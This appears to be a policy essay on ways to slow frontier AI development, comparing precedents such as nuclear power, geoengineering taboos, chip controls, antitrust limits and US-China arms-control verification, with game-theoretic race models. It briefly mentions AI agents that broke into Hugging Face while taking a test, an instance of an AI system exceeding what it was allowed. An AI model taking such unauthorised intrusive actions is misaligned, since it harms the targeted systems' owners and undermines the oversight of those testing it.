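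When a field is young, its scientists largely decide what is acceptable, because politicians and the public defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. The best example is the taboo on geoengineering research. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, which is no longer a young field. The group that matters may be smaller than he assumed, because only a few companies train frontier models. Nearly 1,400 of their employees signed July's statement on pacing. But those employees' pay depends on the next model's success, while climate scientists had no such stake in geoengineering.

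Publication norms are the nearest thing AI has had to a scientific taboo. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version after about six months. Leading companies now keep most of their methods secret, mainly to protect their business. This makes it harder for others to catch up but does not slow the companies themselves.

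### Approval and the cost of safety

An approval body can slow a technology when its members are blamed for harm but not for delay, as members of ethics boards and nuclear regulators are. Korzekwa suggested considering something like an ethics board for AI, though he was unsure whether an AI regulator would have the same incentives. A US regulator might not, because the officials who delayed GPT-5.6 answer to a president who wants to stay ahead of China and could easily blame them for holding back American companies.

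Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, described in a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity how approval within one country could work. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would give a government body a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe enough. Officials would see the company's trade secrets but keep them from its competitors. They would not build AI, just as the FAA certifies aircraft without making them. Carlsmith thinks a safety case for AI should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which is far more than AI companies have to provide now.

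He also wants a workable route to approval, partly because he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a system that can only refuse it. Europe's experience with GM crops suggests that a system that mostly refuses approval can still last for decades once adopted.

The United States had no law of this kind by early December 2026, although the government had used other powers to delay or withdraw models. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for FAA-style testing above a compute threshold. According to Axios, the tests would cover risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader law that would also place outside evaluators in each company and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

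A review just before release could come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and OpenAI had not released one of the models behind them. Limits on building nuclear plants held back the development of nuclear power, but Korzekwa was very uncertain whether limits on releasing AI would hold back its development, since companies might be able to make dangerous systems more capable without releasing them widely. His concern looks stronger now that AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones.

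Safety rules can also slow a technology by making it more expensive. The best example is American nuclear power, particularly the rules that changed while plants were half built. Alexander expected tests to add 1–2% to the cost of training an AI model, which is too little to have a comparable effect. A long wait for approval might have one, because a frontier model is probably worth most in the months before competitors match it.

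Liability also raises costs, but companies pay after the harm is done. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, largely because of lawsuits over accidents, and resumed about ten years later, after Congress had barred most suits over older aircraft. The threat of lawsuits could similarly make an AI company hold back a product that might injure its users. It does much less to prevent the disasters that Grace's readers fear, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and no one would be alive to sue after human extinction.

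### Bans with a simple line

The supersonic ban shows how long a legal ban can last when officials can easily detect violations. For AI, training compute is the easiest thing to measure before a model exists. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties such as assessing risks, but neither stops anyone from training a larger model. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for something closer to a ban. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes Sanders's proposal as forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal.

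Korzekwa's main doubt about such rules was whether regulators could detect violations. It becomes clear fairly early that a company is building a nuclear plant, but a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would probably need access to the company's records or machines to tell the difference. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more directly related to the harm than a limit on compute, but a developer can test for a dangerous capability only after training a model that may have it.

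He also worried that partial success might not be enough. Someone who fears nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, so building fewer plants helps. But if a single powerful AI could endanger the whole world, restraining AI as effectively as nuclear power would still not be enough. This is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a delay, because a delay could be worthwhile even if somebody eventually broke it.

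A treaty extends a legal limit to other countries. The ban on blinding lasers is the best example, but armies hardly wanted the weapon. No treaty limits the development of frontier AI.

### Chips as a point of control

Frontier AI depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to manufacture the chips. Developers install the chips in large data centers that need a lot of power, and each frontier training run is also expensive. Carlsmith considers this supply chain a significant source of leverage, since governments could act on the factories, the chips, the data centers or the amount of compute in a training run.

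The earlier cases offer no close equivalent. The Broad Institute uses its CRISPR patents to forbid licensees to edit embryos for reproduction, but a scientist who ignores the patents can still do the work. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they rely heavily on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. Powerful AI has so far needed large facilities and easily tracked equipment, and Korzekwa wrote in 2023 that the lessons of nuclear power would apply better if it turned out to need both.

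Governments could use familiar methods such as reporting and inspections. Carlsmith also mentions Aguirre's proposals for controls built into the hardware. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, limit its own speed or provide evidence of how a developer trained a model.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though mainly to protect its own lead. In his November essay, Amodei wanted to keep these controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Officials could adapt some of the controls to slow AI generally, but they would have to restrict American companies as well.

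### Why algorithms are harder to restrain

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose the leading developers pause while an illegal project continues with a fraction *f* of their compute. The project catches up once better algorithms have cut the compute it needs to that fraction of the original amount. With an 8-month halving time, this takes 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months. The table also gives results for both ends of the confidence interval.

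| Illegal project's share of the leaders' compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

These times assume that algorithms keep improving at their past rate and that the illegal project has access to the improvements. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on AI and they have less compute for experiments. But AI systems could speed up the research, and Amodei believes they have been doing so since the summer of 2026, so an estimate from 2024 could understate the current pace.

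A fixed compute threshold also becomes obsolete quickly. With an 8-month halving time, a cap on training compute would have to fall by almost two thirds every year to stay equally strict.

Restricting algorithmic research would be much harder than restricting chips, because the research needs no special factory. Researchers do need compute to test their ideas, so chip controls would slow them somewhat. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could deter most illegal research within its own borders, as governments already do for some work on chemical and biological weapons. But to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing it would take a level of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

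He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent anyone from deploying an AI that could end the world for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. He doubts that a pause could last for decades. The estimate depends on how much compute escapes the controls, which nobody knows yet, but it makes a temporary delay look much more feasible than a permanent ban.

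### Local opposition to data centers

Data centers give people who dislike AI something nearby to oppose. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counted 833 opposition groups across 49 American states. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported in June that local governments had passed more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026.

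Many of these measures come before any developer has proposed a project. Data Center Watch (2026) explains in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that the pauses give officials time to write rules on land use, water and electricity. New York has gone furthest, with a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that governors and legislators in other states have hesitated to follow it.

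How much this has slowed the industry depends on the measure. The 75 projects in Stan's headline are those that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. The total for the six months is 120 projects worth almost $200 billion.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a much lower estimate by checking moratoriums against individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that companies planned about 21 gigawatts of data centers in areas with a moratorium, but the moratoriums would probably delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. Most moratoriums did not cover the site, did not affect the permit or came at the wrong time. These three projects amount to about 6% of the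 38 gigawatts the analysts expected to come online in 2027.

The figures are compatible because SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoriums, and opponents can also stop a project in other ways, such as persuading officials to refuse it. SemiAnalysis also left out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, which could matter more than hundreds of county rules. But a project blocked in one town may move to another, so the value of blocked projects overstates the loss of compute.

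Nuclear power is the best precedent, because local protests such as the one at Bodega Bay helped build national organizations that pushed for tighter rules. But a power plant has to connect to the region it serves, whereas a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity. Many communities also care more about getting better terms than about stopping AI, and Chang notes that some use the pause to negotiate benefits. If opposition made data centers scarce, frontier companies could probably outbid most other users for the remaining space, so ordinary computing might slow first.

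### Money, customers and accidents

Some technologies slowed because funders or buyers withdrew. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat when foreign buyers made clear they would refuse it, and AI research shrank during the AI winters. Public agencies paid for much of that research, so a few officials could cut it sharply. Frontier AI now depends mainly on private investors who expect enormous profits. Berkowitz suggests that a slowdown might still leave the companies with "slightly less historic riches". If so, investors might tolerate a slowdown but would have little reason to demand one.

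Large customers could have more influence. A government or a bank could refuse to buy models from any developer that did not admit outside evaluators. European supermarkets changed what their suppliers sold in a similar way, by refusing GM ingredients. This would favor safer products, but it would slow AI only if the evaluators could delay a model's release.

Accidents can turn opinion much faster than a consumer campaign can. Korzekwa noticed that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He could not tell how much such events had caused the opposition and how much they had given existing opponents a memorable example. Fukushima seems to have done both in Germany, since it revived a nuclear phase-out plan that an existing movement had won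 once before.

The public may also draw a different lesson than experts would. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but many people took it as a reason to abolish them. The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest AI counterpart to such an accident so far. By September legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, but by early December Congress had passed no limit on the pace of AI development.

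### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Competing AI companies that agree to slow down may break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But some are illegal per se, meaning that a court will not consider any justification.

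Antitrust law usually treats agreements to limit output as per se illegal. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause takes this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The scientists who paused gene splicing in 1974 did not have this problem because they had no products to withhold.

Safety might not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But the companies' lawyers also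 have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause:

- If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, the risk is low, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still restrict another's products.
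- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may treat it as illegal per se.

Firm commitments, shared warnings, checks and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Legal uncertainty already discourages more modest cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, even about security.

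On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Much of the alleged coordination consists of executives publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals on the same day, which seems weak evidence of a binding agreement. David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Either company could do so alone with little antitrust risk, but it would bear the whole commercial cost.

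Amodei had asked the government for only a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators, and the Trump administration dismissed the bid as the companies' attempt to protect their own position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

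Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common view was that federal agencies should publish guidance or issue business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted only a handful of unnamed experts, so their views are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

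The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and were considering new ones. DLA Piper (2026) gives April 24 as the deadline for public comments. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security, meaning a category of cooperation they would promise not to challenge. Felstead had proposed safe harbors in Lawfare that March, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had already asked for guidance on safety cooperation. Guidance would reassure the companies, but it would not stop customers or states from suing.

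A law requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other to stop. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would also be closer to the historical record, since the FAA limited how fast airlines could fly without needing an agreement among them.

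### The methods compared

| Method | Best case | What it needs | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' norms | Taboo on geoengineering research | A small field whose members value their reputation | Publication norms, voluntary pauses | A large field with careers and profits at stake; antitrust law |
| Approval before use | Ethics boards and challenge trials | Reviewers who take the blame for harm but not for delay | Review before training or release | Models can do harm before release; politicians may punish delay |
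| Costly safety rules | American nuclear power | Long projects that become expensive to delay | Mandatory tests, outside evaluators, liability | Costs are small beside expected profits |
| Ban with a simple threshold | Supersonic flight over land | Violations that are easy to detect | Limits on compute or capability | Better algorithms make a fixed compute limit obsolete |
| Treaty | Blinding lasers | Governments that can do without the technology | An international limit on frontier models | The leading countries want the technology badly |
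| Control of a scarce input | Controls on enriched uranium and plutonium | Few suppliers and no easy substitute | Control of chip supply | Better algorithms reduce the need for chips |
| Loss of funding or customers | GM wheat | Buyers or funders who can afford to refuse | Customers that insist on outside evaluation | Investors expect enormous profits |
| Local opposition | Early protests against nuclear plants | A site that neighbors can block | Data center moratoriums | Developers can build elsewhere |
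| Warning shot | Fukushima's effect in Germany | An existing movement with a plan ready | The Hugging Face break-in | Nobody can predict the timing or the public's response |

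## Whether competition rules out restraint on AI

A country's laws can restrain all of its own AI companies but not its foreign rivals, and many people conclude that competition therefore rules out restraint. In its strongest form, their argument is that advanced AI could give its owner better weapons and a much larger share of the world's economy. Because AI now helps to build its successors, even a small lead may grow quickly, and a country that slows down may never catch up. Governments understand this and expect their rivals to continue, so even a government that fears AI would rather build it first than leave it to a country it trusts less.

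Some leaders do describe technology as a contest. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying of relations with China that "whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

Most of the earlier cases are weak evidence against the objection that competition rules out restraint on AI. Europe was not threatened when other countries grew more GM maize, and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. Game theory is more useful for checking the objection's logic, and the history of nuclear weapons is more useful for checking whether rivals behave as it predicts.

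### Grace's three games

Grace examines the logic with three small games. In each, two players decide whether to build something or hold back, and building costs 1.

Her first game is an ordinary arms race. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, getting 9 instead of 0 if the other holds back and losing 1 instead of 10 if the other builds. But both would be better off if neither built, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

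In the second game, which Grace calls the suicide race, if either player builds, that destroys everything and each player loses 10. Neither player has a reason to build, even if the other is going to.

The third game lies between these. If anybody builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that costs each player 10. If the disaster doesn't happen, the rules of the arms race apply. Grace works this out for a 50% chance of disaster, but the payoffs are easy to derive for any *p*:

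- A player who builds alone pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*.
- If both build, each expects −1 − 10*p*.
- A player who holds back while the other builds gets −10, losing 10 either to the disaster or to the builder.
- If neither builds, both get 0.

If the rival holds back, building is the better choice when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, which means *p* is below 0.9.

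| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Never build |

Between 45% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Carlsmith thinks AI may be more like this than like a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and the chance to shape the world afterward may not be worth the added risk.

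A stag hunt offers more hope of cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma, but that cooperation can still be fragile. In Grace's game, if the chance of disaster is 50%, building becomes the better choice once a player thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to build. If the chance of disaster is 75%, that threshold rises to 80%. Carlsmith warns that expecting a rival to defect can be self-fulfilling. A little suspicion can be enough, since at a 50% chance of disaster even a player who is 75% sure of the rival's restraint should build.

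The thresholds of 45% and 90% depend on Grace's payoffs, which she made up. She points out that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of research. If the disaster took 100 from each player's payoff instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%, because a player who holds back while the rival builds suffers any disaster anyway. A worse disaster therefore gives both players a much stronger reason to keep to mutual restraint, but no reason to hold back alone.

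The game also leaves out any danger that a second builder might add. If each attempt had its own independent chance of disaster, the upper threshold, above which a player should hold back even if the rival builds, would fall to about 68% with Grace's original payoffs.

### A race that includes safety work

Grace also made a more detailed spreadsheet model, in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more effort a player puts into capabilities relative to the other, the more likely it is to build human-level AI first. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The result also depends on what the winner does with AI that turns out to be safe.

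In one of her examples, a player in the model does best by spending everything on safety, even though the assumptions seem to favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and, even with aligned AI, has a 5% chance of ending up with a fairly bad outcome. A player who also spends nothing on safety has a 50% chance of winning, while one who spends everything on it is certain to lose.

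This happens because half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. If that removes half of the danger from the rival's AI, the 14% chance of doom or a mediocre future falls to 7%. The player gives up an even chance of winning, but the rival would waste only about 5% of the good outcomes, so the added safety is worth more than the chance of winning.

The result depends on safety research carrying over to the rival. If the rival ignored the research, a player who did only safety work would lose the race and leave the winner's AI just as dangerous. Grace calls the models flawed in many ways and uses them mainly to argue that it is far from obvious whether a competitor should speed up or slow down.

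She also asks whether losing would be so terrible. She suggests that if a foreign country managed to align its AI, its people might create about as good a future as Americans would. The friends she argues with reply that the other side might be more foolish, or might permanently impose a bad version of its values. So the players may actually disagree about the size of the prize, which her simple games fix at 10.

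### What the games leave out

In the simple games, a builder gains from AI only what it takes from someone else. Real AI could also make both countries richer and healthier. If each builder gained an extra 5 whenever there was no disaster, both players would do better by building than by holding back together, as long as *p* was below about 27%. A government that saw AI this way would not want a slowdown even if its rivals promised to join. Trump's comparison of AI with the industrial revolution suggests he is closer to this view than to seeing AI as a race everyone would be glad to escape.

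Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts the chance of disaster at 60% and the other at 20%. The optimist will build whatever the other does. The pessimist, knowing this, expects to lose 10 by holding back and 7 by building, so both build. Carlsmith notes that a rival who doesn't believe in the danger can make the situation worse than either standard game, because that rival may not want an agreement that everyone slow down.

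Trust is harder with more players. If three rivals each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them built. If Grace's payoffs carried over to this larger game, that 27% chance would be enough to justify building when the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a strong reason to consider agreements among the few countries that could soon build frontier AI, before their number grows.

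The games also treat any lead as decisive and allow no time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, through the spread of algorithms and other knowledge. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. By this estimate, the leader could stop alone for almost a year without being overtaken. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

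The leader may regain its lead even if the follower passes it. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower overtakes during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first because its research is faster. Being overtaken is then a disaster only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something decisive. Gan based several of the inputs on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact times are illustrative. But the effect is plausible, and it gives a leading country more room to slow down than the simple objection implies.

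### The hydrogen bomb

The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is probably the best historical evidence for the objection. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some officials and scientists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

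In October 1949, the scientists on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission unanimously advised against a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. He and five others, including Lee DuBridge, who later advised Nixon on biological weapons, thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They argued that outsiders could detect a test and that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to respond to a violation.

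Fermi and Rabi proposed mutual restraint, with a means of verification and a fallback if it failed. The plan was reasonable, but the government never tried it. On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to a well-known account, he had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he concluded that the United States had no choice.

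In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, and several colleagues suggested postponing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb to seek a ban on testing. The government rejected that too and tested a large hydrogen device that November. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb program, which started before Truman decided to pursue the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, one of the program's leading physicists, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in the 1970s that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time, relying on large atomic bombs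 meanwhile. York had the benefit of hindsight, however. In early 1950 neither side had a workable design, and Truman could not know how long one would take.

In Grace's terms, building the bomb had almost no chance of destroying its builder. The danger came from using it in a war, so her game predicts that both sides would build it. If governments believed that training an advanced AI could kill the people who train it, they would have a reason for restraint that Truman lacked.

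The United States also gained less from building the atomic bomb first than the objection implies. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not let it control Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A country that got advanced AI first might have more success, but a monopoly on a technology does not guarantee a decisive victory.

### Nuclear programs that countries abandoned

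Most countries that considered or started a nuclear weapons program ended up without the weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden and many others stopped before building a bomb, and some countries gave up weapons they already had.

| Country | What it gave up | What probably persuaded it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, by 1991 | A reduced military threat and a wish to end its isolation |
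| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programs that had not produced a bomb | New civilian governments, better relations and mutual inspections |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Secret programs, in the 1970s and 1980s | Pressure from the United States, which also helped protect them |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet weapons on their territory, by 1996 | Money, security assurances and lack of full control over the weapons |
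| Libya | An unfinished program, in 2003 | Sanctions and a wish for better relations with the West |

These decisions are strong evidence against the claim that every country able to build a powerful weapon will do so, but weaker evidence about the leading competitors in a race. South Korea and Taiwan faced dangerous enemies, but they depended on an ally that could pressure them to stop. No country has comparable influence over the United States or China.

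Argentina and Brazil are a closer match, because they were rivals and gave up their nuclear programs at about the same time. In 1991 they created a joint agency whose inspectors check nuclear material in both countries. But neither expected the other to invade. For governments that do fear an invasion, Ukraine's experience is discouraging. Other countries promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

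### Treaties between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while preparing for war with each other, though neither gave them up. In 1958, they and Britain informally stopped nuclear tests. This halt was voluntary and unverified, and it lasted almost three years. It then collapsed very quickly. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a long series that included the largest explosion ever made, and the United States resumed within two weeks.

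Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They allowed underground tests to continue, mainly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. Countries negotiating limits on AI would be tempted to make the same compromise and ban only what they could detect from a distance.

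In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that sharply limited defenses against long-range missiles. It is an especially relevant precedent because each side feared that good defenses would let the other attack without suffering much in return. Both gave up the chance of a decisive advantage, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. However, missile defenses of the time were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, so neither country gave up much effective protection.

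In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Even so, the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000.

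Rivalry therefore didn't prevent agreements, even on weapons that both sides considered vital. But most of the limits came after each country could destroy the other, so neither had to give up its basic protection. A limit on frontier AI would require governments to stop before they knew how powerful the next models would be or whether a rival's models could defeat them.

### What the United States and China could check

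Neither country is likely to accept a limit it can't verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they can't trust others to do the same, because they could end up at a strategic disadvantage. It describes ways to account for the computing chips have done, search for hidden backdoors in hardware, and protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Whistleblowers could be important, since a defector gave outsiders the decisive evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program.

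Data centers and chips are the easiest things to check. In the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause by the United States and China, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centers.

Gan calculates how likely a country must be to catch a cheating rival in time for mutual restraint to hold. In the baseline example, a country's payoff is 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. It also gets 1 if it cheats but its rival catches it in time and resumes racing. Cheating is therefore no better than restraint if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. But at that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that feared permanent defeat would want a much higher chance of catching its rival than Gan's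 minimum.

Monitoring also has to improve as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding compute, so the later a follower cheats, the less time it needs to catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. In the example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start.

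These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, without evidence of how either government values survival or control. The trend is more reliable, but it depends on both sides being allowed to keep adding compute. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

Even if nobody added compute, better algorithms would let a hidden project catch up with few chips. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centers, but would struggle to be as sure that no secret team was improving algorithms on chips that inspectors had missed. China would have the same difficulty with the United States.

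Ending the pause safely might also expose valuable algorithms, because international reviewers would need to study the safety case for a stronger model before letting a country train it. If a reviewer leaked the algorithms, secret projects could use them to catch up faster. A complete halt is easier to supervise because nobody has to show reviewers a new method, but Carlsmith expects governments to be less willing to accept a halt.

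If inspections broke down, countries might threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on each other's data centers. Carlsmith mentions building approved data centers where the other side could easily attack them, to give both sides more confidence in the agreement. Such threats could deter cheating but could also start a war between nuclear powers. An agreement that relied on them would have to define violations very clearly.

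### Ceding ground to China

Carlsmith worries that even a well-run slowdown could let authoritarian governments overtake democracies and use AI to gain enormous or even permanent power. This could happen if democracies regulated their own companies while authoritarian rivals kept developing AI, if an international pause gave those rivals time to catch up, or if safety reviews revealed American methods to them. He supports building the ability to restrain AI, but thinks people worried about safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

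Freezing AI development in every country would reduce the problem, at least in principle, but might not remove it. Gan's calculations show that the gap in capability could stay the same while the time needed to close it shrank.

China might also be the country asking for restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use it to develop superintelligence and threatens war. The two countries then agree to a deal in which China mainly checks that American development stays slow, perhaps in exchange for older models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario is extreme, but it illustrates that a country that is behind also has reason to fear its rival's progress, and may want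 a slowdown more than the leader does.

So far, neither government has offered one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the countries would hold talks by November. Lonergan points out that the planned talks and the channel for reporting incidents include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain innovation. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. Such steps sometimes come before stronger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than two months before they signed the 1963 test ban, though they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for years.

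Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would limit how armies use AI, but not how fast companies improve it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also said that American companies had to keep their technological lead. Before the meeting, the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing AI while continuing to compete.

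Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than talk of a race implies, especially while it restricts the chips China can buy. But he was defending the administration's chip policy. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap in models with better algorithms or by renting chips abroad, though the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on such rentals that week.

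Leicht and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in September, were cautious about a slowdown but did not rule one out. Singer thought the science of verification was still too young to show what was technically possible. Leicht warned that the risk would be almost as great if even one major developer refused to slow down. This is the weakness of using nuclear arms control as a model for AI, since a nuclear treaty between the two largest powers was useful even though smaller powers stayed outside it.

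### Is AI a special case?

Competition will probably be harder to control in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Unlike bombs, AI can speed up its own development, so an early lead could grow. The same model can write software, plan a military operation and run a business, so governments can't separate its military uses from its commercial ones as easily as they separated bombs from power plants. A secret AI program may also need only enough chips and good algorithms, while a nuclear weapons program needs enriched uranium or plutonium and, usually, a test that others can detect.

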